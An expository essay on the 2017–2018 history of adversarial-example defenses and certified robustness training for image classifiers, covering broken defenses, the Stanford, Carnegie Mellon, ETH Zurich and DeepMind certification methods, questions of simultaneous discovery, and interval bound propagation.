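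Adversarial training with a single-step attack also turned out to be weaker than it looked. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported that it lowered a network's error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the trained network made slightly more errors (19.6%) on adversarial examples made on the original network, an early sign of this weakness. In May 2017, Tramèr and colleagues traced such results to gradient masking as well, and found that even undefended networks could easily classify the images the attack produced on the adversarially trained networks.

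Other researchers had turned from classifying adversarial examples correctly to detecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Against an attacker who knew about the detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector, a network with an additional class for adversarial images, caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST by an attacker unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only 10% larger than without the defense.

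### The ICLR 2018 defenses

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018. In a talk on the study, they counted 13 accepted defense papers and said that these nine claimed security against an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no certificate. They posted the first version of their paper on 1 February, three days after ICLR was due to announce its decisions.

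Seven of the nine defenses relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design denied the attacker a useful gradient. Some included a step that has no gradient, such as rounding pixel values. Others added randomness, so the gradient changed from run to run, and others repeated a computation so many times that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues used smooth approximations of the steps that obstructed the gradient and averaged over the randomness. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other partially.

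| Defense | Dataset | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (a coarse code for pixel values) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding an image from clean patches | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
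| PixelDefend, which replaces an image with a more typical one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

Most of these tests used a radius of 0.031, but the test of cascade adversarial training used 0.015, and the input transformations were tested with an ℓ2 attack. The last two defenses in the table did not obfuscate gradients, and their claims held up. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training reduced accuracy below the 47% that PGD adversarial training kept alone.

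The partially broken defense was Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues had counted it as completely broken in the first version of their paper, where they reported seven successes out of eight defenses. They later explained that its accuracy would fall to zero if it worked exactly as its theory describes, but that imperfections in the real version made some attacks fail.

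Athalye and colleagues left out two papers with certificates, the Stanford paper and the one by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi. The abstract of the first version still referred to "all defenses accepted to ICLR 2018", and only the published abstract says "non-certified". Leaving out the Stanford paper was reasonable, since no attack could have refuted its claim unless the proof or code contained a mistake. But the study is not evidence that certified defenses performed better on the same task, because most of the broken defenses were for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and the Stanford paper's certificate covered only a small MNIST network.

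### DeepMind's study of weak attacks

Two weeks later, a DeepMind team reached similar conclusions in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018). Their attack estimates a useful direction from many small random changes to the image instead of using gradients. It reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to below 10%. The starting figure is higher than the 46% in the table, presumably because it comes from a different test of the same defense. Accuracy with PGD adversarial training stayed at about 47%.

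Uesato and colleagues also defined how far an attack can mislead the person running it. If $L(\theta)$ is the true worst-case loss of a network with weights θ, and $\hat L(\theta,f)$ is the loss that attack $f$ finds, then

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f) = L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f).$$

When the loss counts mistakes, obscurity is the worst-case error minus the attack error. A stronger attack can show that obscurity is large, but showing that it is small requires an upper bound on the worst-case error, which a certificate provides. With PGD as the attack, the certificates alone show that obscurity is at most 1.71 percentage points for Carnegie Mellon's MNIST network and 19 points for Stanford's.

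Uesato and colleagues did not compute such limits, but they singled out training methods that optimize certificates, citing work from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and noted that these methods often make a network easy to analyze by design. Pushmeet Kohli, one of Uesato's co-authors, also co-wrote DeepMind's March verification paper, so at least one member of the verification team was thinking about both broken defenses and certified training by mid-February.

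### What the dates allow

The Stanford submission and the first Carnegie Mellon version appeared about three months before the ICLR study, so that study's February results cannot have prompted either method. Earlier failures could have, since Carlini and Wagner had broken distillation by the summer of 2016, and the papers on single-step training and on the ten detectors were online in May 2017, five months before the ICLR deadline.

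Kolter and Wong's case for guarantees did not need the ICLR results, though the published Carnegie Mellon paper can give the impression that it did. In its introduction, they write that gradient obfuscation is being "simultaneously broken" and improved, and they cite Athalye and colleagues for the breaking. They must have added this after February 2018, in either the March or the June revision. The other failures they list are older and include distillation, the detectors, and a claim that rotation and scaling make adversarial examples harmless in realistic settings, which other researchers refuted in 2017.

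Raghunathan and colleagues name distillation and single-step training as defenses that later attacks defeated. They revised their paper after October 2017, so the submitted introduction may have been different, but both failures were public by then. Athalye and colleagues mention in their acknowledgments that Raghunathan commented on an early draft of the ICLR study, so the two groups were in contact, but probably only after the Stanford group had its method.

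The failures of May 2017 also came too late to explain Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee, which appeared that same month. The failure of distillation might have influenced them, but the work on single-step training and detectors could hardly have.

The dates allow for an influence on DeepMind's work. In the verification paper, dated 20 March, Dvijotham and colleagues cite both February studies to argue that testing against particular attacks is not enough and that networks need provable guarantees. Kohli would have known the results of DeepMind's own study before it came out. But the verification paper came only seven weeks after the ICLR study, which is very little time to develop a general verifier, prove several theorems and run the experiments. The project had probably begun before February, and the two studies gave it a stronger justification.

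Dvijotham and colleagues had another reason for wanting proofs, unrelated to broken defenses. In safety-critical uses, a network may have to meet a condition on every allowed input, for example that its output never falls when an input rises. Good average performance on test data cannot prove that it does, even if nobody is attacking the network.

### Were the stated motives conventional?

Researchers often complained about failed defenses in 2017, including some who did not turn to proofs. That June, Mądry and colleagues objected that earlier defenses gave no clear guarantee and that nobody could be certain an attack had found the worst example. They responded by training against a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues added perturbations from other networks to the training data and, in a later version of their paper, wrote that stronger formal guarantees seemed out of reach for tasks as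 large as ImageNet.

Carlini and Wagner concluded from the ten broken detectors that researchers needed to test defenses better. Two years later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published a guide to testing defenses, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), because other researchers still quickly found most new defenses to be incorrect.

The failures gave everyone a reason to be dissatisfied, but they do not explain why a few groups chose proofs while others chose stronger attacks or better tests. An introduction that mentions an arms race is weak evidence of what led to a paper's method, even if the motive is sincere, because the same paragraph could have introduced a different solution.

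The mathematics is better evidence, at least for Stanford. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that distillation and single-step training had failed because of gradient masking, then replace the gradient at the original input with the steepest gradient anywhere in the box around it. This seems to respond directly to the earlier failures. The evidence is not conclusive, because researchers often don't present ideas in the order they found them, and Hein and Andriushchenko had already used the same kind of bound.

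The Carnegie Mellon derivation has no such step. It starts from robust optimization and a linear program for ReLU networks, and it does not depend on distillation. Kolter and Wong's detector does address one of the failures they mention, but it comes directly from the certificate. For this group, broken defenses probably made the problem seem more urgent without suggesting how to solve it.

### The defense that held

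PGD adversarial training largely withstood the attacks of February 2018. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it obfuscated gradients, and in their talk they listed it as a defense they could not break at all. Mądry and colleagues had also published their networks and invited others to attack them.

The success of PGD training weakened the practical case for certificates. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. When Tjeng and colleagues tested the Carnegie Mellon method at that radius, it could guarantee only about 65% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, PGD training kept 47% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.031, while DeepMind's certified network of May 2018 had a guaranteed accuracy of about 27% at ε = 0.03.

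It also makes one of Kolter and Wong's arguments look too strong. They wrote that anything less than a guarantee amounts to "security through obscurity" and will ultimately fail. They cited PGD training as an improved form of gradient obfuscation, although Athalye and colleagues, whom they cited in the same sentence, had found that it was not obfuscation.

In October 2017, nobody could know how well PGD training would hold up. It had been public for about four months, and distillation had lasted about eight months before Carlini and Wagner broke it. Surviving more attacks would not have settled the question either because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a single successful attack breaks a defense, so a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

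Kolter and Wong describe their work as the next step after Mądry and colleagues in connecting adversarial examples with robust optimization. They kept the same min–max objective but replaced PGD with a certificate. The success of PGD training thus seems to have shaped Kolter and Wong's method more directly than the failure of any earlier defense.

Eric Wong later worked on adversarial training as well. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), he and Rice found that single-step training, which the Stanford researchers had cited as a failed defense, works about as well as PGD training if the attack starts from a random point in the box. Their CIFAR-10 network had 45% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255 after six minutes of training.

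## What did deadlines, earlier verifiers and shared tools contribute?

Conference deadlines are the simplest explanation for papers that appear together. If deadlines were the cause, each paper should have become public near the deadline of the conference that accepted it, and two did. The deadline for ICLR's conference track was 27 October 2017, and the Stanford submission was online by about then. UAI, the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, closed submissions on 9 March 2018, and DeepMind's verification paper is dated 20 March.

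The Carnegie Mellon paper does not fit the deadline explanation. ICML published it and had a single deadline, on 9 February 2018, but Kolter and Wong had posted their first version fourteen weeks earlier.

| Paper | Conference | Submission deadline | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | ICLR | 27 October 2017 | About 27 October 2017 |
| ETH Zurich, *AI2* | IEEE Security and Privacy | 1 December 2017 at the latest | By May 2018 |
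| Carnegie Mellon | ICML | 9 February 2018 | 2 November 2017 |
| ETH Zurich, training | ICML | 9 February 2018 | By July 2018 |
| DeepMind, verification | UAI | 9 March 2018 | 20 March 2018 |

DeepMind's training paper and the Carnegie Mellon group's follow-up on larger networks both came out in May 2018. The timing may be due to the 18 May deadline for that year's Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), given in its *Call For Papers* (2018). According to UAI's *Submission Instructions*, its organizers planned to announce their decisions before the NIPS deadline, presumably so that researchers could resubmit rejected papers there.

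### What the deadlines reveal about ETH Zurich

The deadlines are more useful for dating the ETH work, which is otherwise dated only by two meetings. IEEE took submissions for its security symposium on the first of every month. A paper submitted by 1 December 2017 could appear at the May 2018 meeting if the reviewers accepted it without changes. If they asked for a revision, the original had to arrive by 1 November, the day before Kolter and Wong posted their first version. Even the later deadline was only 29 days after that posting, too few to read their paper and then build and test AI2. This timing is better evidence than the missing citations that ETH's verifier had a separate origin.

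AI2 was probably also available to read before the May meeting. IEEE put accepted papers online as soon as it had their final versions, and under its timetable it should have had the final version of even a revised paper by about the start of April.

Mirman and colleagues at ETH presented their training method at ICML in July, but they must have submitted a version by the 9 February deadline, about three months before DeepMind's training paper came out. Judging by submission dates, three of the four training methods existed within fifteen weeks of one another. ETH may well have been third and DeepMind fourth, although nobody outside DeepMind knows when its team began. The ETH group already had a verifier, so the fourteen weeks between the first Carnegie Mellon version and the ICML deadline were still long enough for it to take up the idea of certified training.

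The UAI deadline came only five weeks after the first version of the ICLR study, so the breaking of defenses in February 2018 had little time to influence DeepMind's verifier.

Conference deadlines can hurry or delay a paper by a few months, but they recur every year and apply to every topic in machine learning, so they cannot explain why several groups had a certificate to submit in this particular year.

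### What open review changed

ICLR's open review affected who could learn of whose work. ICLR let authors post their papers elsewhere under their own names during review, but the Stanford group waited until decision day. If the review had been closed, the Stanford paper would have become public almost three months after the Carnegie Mellon one. Kolter and Wong would then look like the first inventors, and the evidence that the Stanford group had worked independently would be largely its own word.

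ICLR also barred authors from revising their papers between the deadline and 27 November, and afterwards it compared every revision with the original submission. The Stanford group therefore could not have quietly added ideas from Carnegie Mellon to its public text in November.

Open review may have caused the short gap between the two papers. Kolter and Wong had no deadline to meet on 2 November, but they had just seen an anonymous paper on the same problem. A group with nearly finished work would then have good reason to post it at once. As far as the papers show, neither author has said this happened, but it would explain the date better than any of the deadlines.

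From November 2017, anyone could read the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon methods, but only reviewers could read ETH's, because ICML and IEEE kept submissions private until acceptance. Consistent with this, DeepMind's March paper cites Stanford and Carnegie Mellon but no work on abstract interpretation. Open review therefore helps explain how the idea spread in 2018, but it cannot have given Stanford and Carnegie Mellon the idea.

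### The exact verifiers of 2017

Exact verifiers are a stronger candidate, because they already checked the property that a certificate guarantees. If they led to certified training, the new methods should use some of the same mathematics.

The verifiers of 2017 worked on small networks. Reluplex handled 300 ReLUs, and Ehlers tested the PLANET verifier on collision avoidance and handwritten digits. Both are SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Raghunathan and colleagues also mention a solver by Huang and others that could analyze the best MNIST networks of the time, but only with approximations that made its results unsound as upper bounds.

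In *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to find the smallest perturbation that changes a network's classification. Reluplex only determines whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius, so they ran it repeatedly at different radii. Each run can halve the range containing the smallest such perturbation, so seven runs narrow a range of 0.4 to about 0.003. They found that PGD training had truly made the network harder to attack, increasing the smallest successful perturbation by an average factor of 4.2.

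The network in that study had only 72 nodes, and the exact results covered ten images. Raghunathan and colleagues asked for the error at ε = 0.05 and learned that the network misclassified six of the ten images, four of them even without an attack. Ten images are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, since the 95% confidence interval around six out of ten runs from about 26% to 88%.

Mixed-integer programming was the other exact approach. It describes each unstable ReLU with a variable *a* that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is not. With ℓ and u again bounding the input $\hat z$, the conditions on the output z are

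$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge \hat z,\qquad z\le u\,a,\qquad z\le \hat z-\ell(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting a = 1 forces z to equal $\hat z$, and setting a = 0 forces it to zero. The solver has to find the right combination of zeros and ones, which can take exponential time.

Such solvers normally begin by letting *a* take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. Multiplying the third condition by −ℓ and the fourth by u, then adding them, eliminates *a* and leaves

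$$z\le\frac{u(\hat z-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

This is the upper edge of the triangle in the Carnegie Mellon relaxation. In the example network, the linear program reached its maximum at the input (1, 0) with each ReLU outputting 1.5, which corresponds to a = 3/4, a ReLU that is three-quarters active. Anyone who wrote down the exact problem in this form and used an ordinary solver was therefore computing Kolter and Wong's relaxation as a first step. Kolter and Wong's contribution was to stop at that step, compute the bound through a backward pass, and train on it.

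Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that Kolter and Wong's relaxation and DeepMind's bound for ReLU networks both correspond to the linear program that Ehlers had published. They hoped to handle larger networks and more kinds of activation function than the exact verifiers could, because most SMT solvers cope badly with nonlinear arithmetic.

The Stanford bound uses none of this mathematics, although Reluplex came from the same university. The people Raghunathan and colleagues thank for experimental results include Guy Katz, who worked on both Reluplex and the ground-truth study. The group certainly knew about exact verification by the time of the final version of its paper, but exact solvers were too slow for training, so that work mainly gave it a reason to look for another approach. ETH compared its methods with Reluplex in experiments, but those methods came from program analysis.

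The exact verifiers supplied part of the solution at Carnegie Mellon and DeepMind, but at most they helped the other two groups define the problem and see which approaches were too slow.

### A shared statement of the problem

Mądry and colleagues released their adversarial training paper in June 2017, four months before the Stanford submission, and all four groups cite it. If the paper gave them a common problem, one would expect them to have adopted its objective, attack and benchmarks.

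All four papers compared their certificates with the PGD attack or tested networks that others had trained against it. Raghunathan and colleagues used Mądry and colleagues' large network as "a rough ceiling" for what they could hope to achieve.

The min–max objective influenced the two groups less evenly. Kolter and Wong used it directly, but the Stanford group's objective would have made sense without it. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that robust optimization alone would not have helped them, because it leads back to the same intractable search for the worst perturbation.

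Mądry and colleagues popularized this formulation, but parts of it were older. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had described adversarial training as robust optimization in *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015). Raghunathan and colleagues credit the ℓ∞ constraint to the 2014 paper by Szegedy and others that first reported adversarial examples in neural networks.

Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 in their main MNIST experiments, while all four groups reported their best-known MNIST certificates at 0.1, so the benchmark radius did not come straight from that work either. The groups probably used the smaller value because the early bounds were too loose at 0.3, as later tests of the Carnegie Mellon method suggest. It is not much of a coincidence that two groups would choose the same round number if their methods could handle it.

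The June paper's clearest contribution was to separate what attacks could show from what only a proof could. Mądry and colleagues suggested that their networks were secure against any attacker who relies on gradients. Raghunathan and colleagues replied that this rested on the observation that PGD did about as well as any other gradient method, and came with no formal guarantee. The June paper clearly defined a quantity and gave a good lower bound on it, but no upper bound.

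### What each group already knew

The groups' earlier work should predict which kind of mathematics each one used, and it does so quite well.

Kolter and Wong, at Carnegie Mellon, had both worked on convex optimization. With Alnur Ali, they had published *A Semismooth Newton Method for Fast, Generic Convex Programming* (2017), which describes a general solver. Kolter and Brandon Amos had also written *OptNet* (2017), which describes how to place a small optimization problem inside a neural network and differentiate through its solution. Turning a linear program into a training loss was a natural next step.

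Two of the three Stanford authors, Steinhardt and Liang, had worked with Pang Wei Koh on *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), whose title is close to that of their later paper. A poisoning attacker corrupts the training data instead of the input to a finished classifier. The 2017 paper bounds the loss that any attack from a broad family can cause, so the group was already seeking a guarantee against every attack in a family.

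Steinhardt had earlier worked with the roboticist Russ Tedrake on verifying systems that move under random disturbances. Engineers in that field often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that never rises as the system moves, so the system can't reach any state where the quantity is higher than at the start. Raghunathan and colleagues note that roboticists use such certificates to design controllers as well as to check them. Designing a controller together with its proof resembles training a network together with its certificate. Tedrake later worked on the mixed-integer verifier that tested Kolter and Wong's network.

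DeepMind's Krishnamurthy Dvijotham had studied control theory and used convex optimization to design controllers. Pushmeet Kohli was already working on network verification and co-wrote *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, whose first version appeared at the start of November 2017, within a day or so of the Carnegie Mellon paper. This makes it more likely that DeepMind's interest in verification predates the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon papers, although its dual bound may not.

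The ETH group had the closest match between background and method. Martin Vechev and colleagues had published *Fast Polyhedra Abstract Domain* (2017), which speeds up one of the most precise and computationally demanding forms of abstract interpretation. Swarat Chaudhuri, who co-wrote AI2 with Vechev, had published *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (2012) with Sumit Gulwani and Roberto Lublinerman. It describes how to prove that small changes in a program's input cause only small changes in its output. AI2 addresses the same kind of question for neural networks, treating them as programs.

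Such connections are easy to overrate in hindsight, because experienced researchers have usually published enough that some earlier paper will resemble the new one. Here the resemblance is close enough to be convincing, and it explains why the methods differ. But the groups had had these backgrounds for years, so their backgrounds cannot explain why all four turned to the same problem within a few months.

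### Software and money

All the training methods needed the gradient of a complicated bound with respect to every weight in the network. Automatic differentiation software computes such gradients from the code for the bound. Without it, Kolter and Wong would have had to work out by hand how each weight affects the limits ℓ and u of every later neuron's range.

Raghunathan and colleagues wrote their training program in Google's TensorFlow but had to add the calculation of the largest eigenvalue themselves, using a routine from SciPy, a scientific software library. The gradient of a symmetric matrix B's largest eigenvalue with respect to B is $zz^\top$, where z is the corresponding eigenvector of length 1. Each matrix therefore needs only one eigenvector, and a training step needs nine, one for each pair of classes that it updates. When the two largest eigenvalues were nearly equal, the SciPy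 routine sometimes failed to converge, and the program switched to a slower calculation that finds all the eigenvalues.

TensorFlow had been public since 2015, and researchers had used similar tools for years before that. The Stanford group also used two older programs, the modeling tool YALMIP (2004) and the solver SeDuMi (1999), to check its finished networks. Software made certified training much less work for everyone, but these tools were not new in 2017, and thousands of other researchers had them.

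The acknowledgments give no sign of a common funder that could have pushed the groups toward the same topic. At Stanford, Raghunathan and colleagues thank the Future of Life Institute and the Open Philanthropy Project, two organizations concerned with risks from advanced AI, and Steinhardt also had fellowships from the Hertz Foundation and the US National Science Foundation. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the Carnegie Mellon group. DeepMind was a company with its own budget. The Stanford funders' concerns suit a method that offers guarantees, but acknowledgments rarely show who suggested an idea.

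### Was the idea ripe?

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 discoveries that several people made independently, and argued that inventions depend heavily on the knowledge a culture has already accumulated. Once the necessary knowledge exists, somebody will probably combine it. Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, treated multiple discovery as the normal case. Of the 264 multiple discoveries he had studied with Elinor Barber, 179 had exactly two discoverers. He thought many discoveries with only one known discoverer would have had more if other researchers had not stopped when they saw the result in print.

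If certified training was ripe in this sense, we would expect independent groups to reach it in different ways, other researchers to come close, and the discovery to follow soon after the last thing it required became available.

The Stanford and Carnegie Mellon groups worked separately and used different mathematics. Hein and Andriushchenko had a trainable ℓ2 guarantee five months earlier, and Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi trained for a guarantee on the average loss in the same month as Stanford. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2018) gives a fast linear bound very close to Kolter and Wong's, but uses it only for verification.

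The timing of the ingredients is less clear.

| Ingredient | Available from | Where it mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract interpretation | 1977 | ETH Zurich |
| Semidefinite relaxation of MAXCUT | 1995 | Stanford |
| Adversarial examples in neural networks | 2013 | All four |
| TensorFlow | 2015 | Stanford |
| Triangle relaxation in a network verifier | 2017 | Carnegie Mellon, DeepMind |
| PGD and the min–max objective as a standard benchmark | June 2017 | Carnegie Mellon |

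The Carnegie Mellon method fits the theory that these defenses appeared once their ingredients were available, since it came only a few months after its last ingredient. The Stanford method fits much less well. Its mathematics was available by 1995 and the problem it addresses was known by 2013, so a group with the right training could probably have found it two or three years earlier. The same is true of Box training at ETH, which needs little more than interval arithmetic and a gradient. The availability of ingredients therefore cannot fully explain when these two methods appeared.

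More people were also looking for ideas. ICLR submissions rose from 490 for 2017 to 1,013 for 2018, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2018 statistics*. If twice as many researchers work on a field's open problems, someone will on average find each solution sooner, and a second group is more likely to be close behind. This would produce a multiple discovery even without a new ingredient.

Several groups can discover an idea independently even if it was not inevitable. Suppose that groups find ideas independently and that each idea has one discoverer on average. By chance alone (a Poisson distribution), about 37% of the ideas would have no discoverer, 37% would have one and 26% would have two or more. Among the ideas that were found, 42% would therefore have more than one discoverer, even though over a third of all ideas were missed. A single pair of discoveries, such as those at Stanford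 and Carnegie Mellon, doesn't rule out that certified training could have arrived several years later.

### Choosing the groups afterwards

Writers choose these four groups because their papers are similar and came out close together. This selection makes the coincidence look larger than it was.

The count of four groups depends on what qualifies. Only Stanford and Carnegie Mellon invented certified training for ℓ∞ perturbations without a published example. In the chance model above, 3% of the ideas that anyone found would have four or more independent discoverers, so counting four groups instead of two makes an ordinary coincidence look remarkable. A broader count that included guarantees for other threat models, and fast verifiers without a training method, could add Hein and Andriushchenko, Sinha's group, Lecuyer's group and Weng's group, making eight with less in common. The shared MNIST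 benchmark encourages counting four rather than eight, because it makes some papers easy to compare and leaves the others out of the table.

As the field grew, chance similarities between papers also became more likely, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of papers. The 490 submissions to ICLR 2017 form about 120,000 pairs, and the 1,013 submissions to ICLR 2018 form about 513,000. At an invented rate of one strikingly similar pair per 100,000, we would expect about one accidental match in the first year and five in the second. People also write histories only about the coincidences that occurred.

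The six-day gap between the Stanford deadline and the Carnegie Mellon posting looks more impressive. Two groups that each finish at a random time in the same year have about a 4% chance of finishing within a week of each other. But that calculation assumes the dates are independent, and they may not have been. If Kolter and Wong posted because they had seen the anonymous paper, the gap measures how quickly they reacted, not how close together the two groups finished.

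Merton's argument about abandoned work implies a bias in the opposite direction. A third group may have been working on certified training in November 2017, seen two papers appear within a week, and moved to another problem, leaving no paper to count. Preprints and open review probably make such cases less common than they were in Merton's day, because a group that sees a rival's paper can put its own online within days, as Kolter and Wong did.

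## Which of the four ideas lasted?

Interval arithmetic, the crudest bound the four groups used, became the standard way to train certified networks. ETH Zurich had used it as the Box domain, and DeepMind had used it to find the ranges of hidden neurons. Carnegie Mellon's linear relaxation also lasted, but mainly in programs that check networks after training. Stanford's semidefinite bound and DeepMind's learned verifier have had few direct successors.

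### What the groups did next

Kolter and Wong's bound needed a separate vector for every input coordinate, because it adds up absolute values. In May 2018 Wong and colleagues replaced these vectors with a small number of random ones. Let ν be a vector whose ℓ1 norm the certificate needs, and let r be a random vector whose entries come independently from the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. The product νᵀr then also has a Cauchy distribution, and

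$$\|\nu\|_1 = \mathrm{median}\,\big|\nu^\top r\big| .$$

The median over a few dozen random vectors therefore estimates the norm. This estimate can be too low, so it is good enough for training but not for the final certificate. Training was still slow. Gowal and colleagues later measured two minutes per pass through the data for a small MNIST network with 50 random vectors, against 1.5 seconds for ordinary training.

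Wong and colleagues also arranged networks in a cascade. Each network trains on the examples that the earlier ones could not certify, and a new image gets its answer from the first network that can certify it.

The Stanford group's November 2018 relaxation bounded the ReLU itself instead of the gradient. The equation z = ReLU(x) holds exactly when

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge x,\qquad z(z-x)=0 .$$

The last condition multiplies two unknowns, so the group could again replace unknowns with vectors and products with dot products. Each condition involves at most two layers, so the method works at any depth. The method also accounts for where the input lies. For a single ReLU with a nominal input of −5 and ε = 1, the original Stanford bound was 1, although the ReLU always outputs 0. The new relaxation gives 0.05, even without using the range of the ReLU's output. For the example network it gives 2.41,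 the same as the old bound.

The semidefinite method uses a matrix with a row for every neuron. For Carnegie Mellon's MNIST network, the matrix would have 5,589 rows and about 31 million entries, and each wrong class of each image would need its own semidefinite program. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) still described semidefinite methods as limited to smaller networks.

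The ETH group built a verifier called DeepZ on the zonotope rule that minimizes area. Jovanović and colleagues point out that DeepZ's relaxation is equivalent to Kolter and Wong's, so two of the four ideas had converged by the end of 2018. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) extended the ETH group's training system to ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, two standard image classifiers far deeper than the networks used in the 2018 work.

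### Interval bound propagation

In October 2018, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind dropped the learned multipliers and trained networks using only interval arithmetic, a method they called interval bound propagation (IBP). Much of the improvement came from their loss and training schedule, which differed from ETH's.

IBP computes a lower and an upper limit for each class score. The loss then uses a set of worst-case scores, in which the right class gets its lower limit and every other class gets its upper limit. If z is the vector of ordinary scores and ẑ(ε) the vector of worst-case scores, the training loss is

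$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z,y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(\hat z(\varepsilon),y\big),$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy. (Here κ weights the ordinary loss, whereas in DeepMind's May paper it weighted the certified one.) Training starts with κ = 1 and lowers it slowly to 1/2. Meanwhile ε rises from 0 to its target, which may be larger than the radius used for testing. The best network for ε = 0.1 on MNIST had trained at 0.2.

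The slow start matters because intervals grow fast in an untrained network. A layer with 784 inputs and weights of average size 0.05 multiplies the radius of a box by about 39. Three such layers multiply it by about 60,000, unless the ReLUs reduce some of this growth. Training on a bound that loose can fail outright, as it did in one of ETH's Fashion-MNIST runs. At ε = 0, the box is a single point and the loss is the ordinary one, so the network can learn to classify first and adjust its weights as the box grows. When Gowal and colleagues removed parts of the recipe one at a time, they found the schedule for ε necessary. Replacing cross-entropy with a hinge loss on each margin made the results worse on every dataset.

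IBP took 3.5 seconds per pass on the small MNIST network, less than half the time of adversarial training with seven PGD steps. This speed allowed the group to train larger networks and try many more settings. They compared their certified errors with the best published ones for single networks:

| Dataset | ε | Best earlier | IBP network, interval bound | IBP network, exact verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
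| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.22% | 68.44% | 67.96% |

Using the exact verifier makes IBP look slightly better than it should at ε = 0.1. When the DeepMind group retrained Wong and colleagues' method and checked it in the same way, its certified error at that radius was 3.01%. At the larger radii, the interval bound alone gave IBP a much lower certified error than any published result. That error was within half a percentage point of the exact verifier's result, so training had removed nearly all of the bound's looseness.

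CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 was the exception. Wong and colleagues' method did better there, and the interval bound overstated the IBP network's certified error by about six points (55.88% against 49.98%). A small radius allows higher accuracy, but a network loses some of it when it is trained to keep crude intervals tight.

Gowal and colleagues also trained the first network with a meaningful certificate on ImageNet, using images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255 its certified error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% error for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. Its error on unperturbed images was 84.04%, against 48.84% for an ordinary network, so the result mainly showed that the method could scale.

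### Why looser bounds train better networks

Several groups found that tighter bounds were worse for training, even though a tighter bound certifies more images on any given network. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same convolutional MNIST network with five relaxations at ε = 0.3 and certified each resulting network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured tightness separately, by how much each relaxation could certify on an ordinary network over a range of radii.

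| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Hybrid zonotope with a Box rule for unstable ReLUs | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (equivalent to Carnegie Mellon's) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Certified accuracy is 100% minus the certified error. CROWN uses the upper edge of the Carnegie Mellon triangle and, for each ReLU, picks whichever lower edge leaves less area. CROWN-IBP does the same but computes the ranges of the hidden neurons with interval arithmetic.

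An ideal training procedure would do at least as well with a tighter relaxation as with a looser one. If one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, it certifies at least as many inputs with the same weights, even the weights that are best for the looser one. Jovanović and colleagues concluded that gradient descent fails to find the good weights with the tighter relaxations, and they traced this to two properties of the loss.

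One is the continuity of the bound as the weights change. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight that training can change. For w between −1 and 1, the smallest output is 1. CROWN finds this value when w is zero or negative. As soon as w becomes positive, CROWN switches to the other lower edge, and its bound drops from 1 to w, which is close to 0. The gradient on one side of such a jump contains no information about the other side. The hybrid zonotope has similar jumps where a ReLU becomes stable, but IBP and DeepZ have none.

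The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. IBP's limits are piecewise linear in the weights of the first layer. DeepZ scales each unstable ReLU by u/(u − ℓ), where both u and ℓ depend on the weights, and later layers multiply and add these ratios. In the worst case, a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons has a bound that is a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. A more complicated function tends to have more local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

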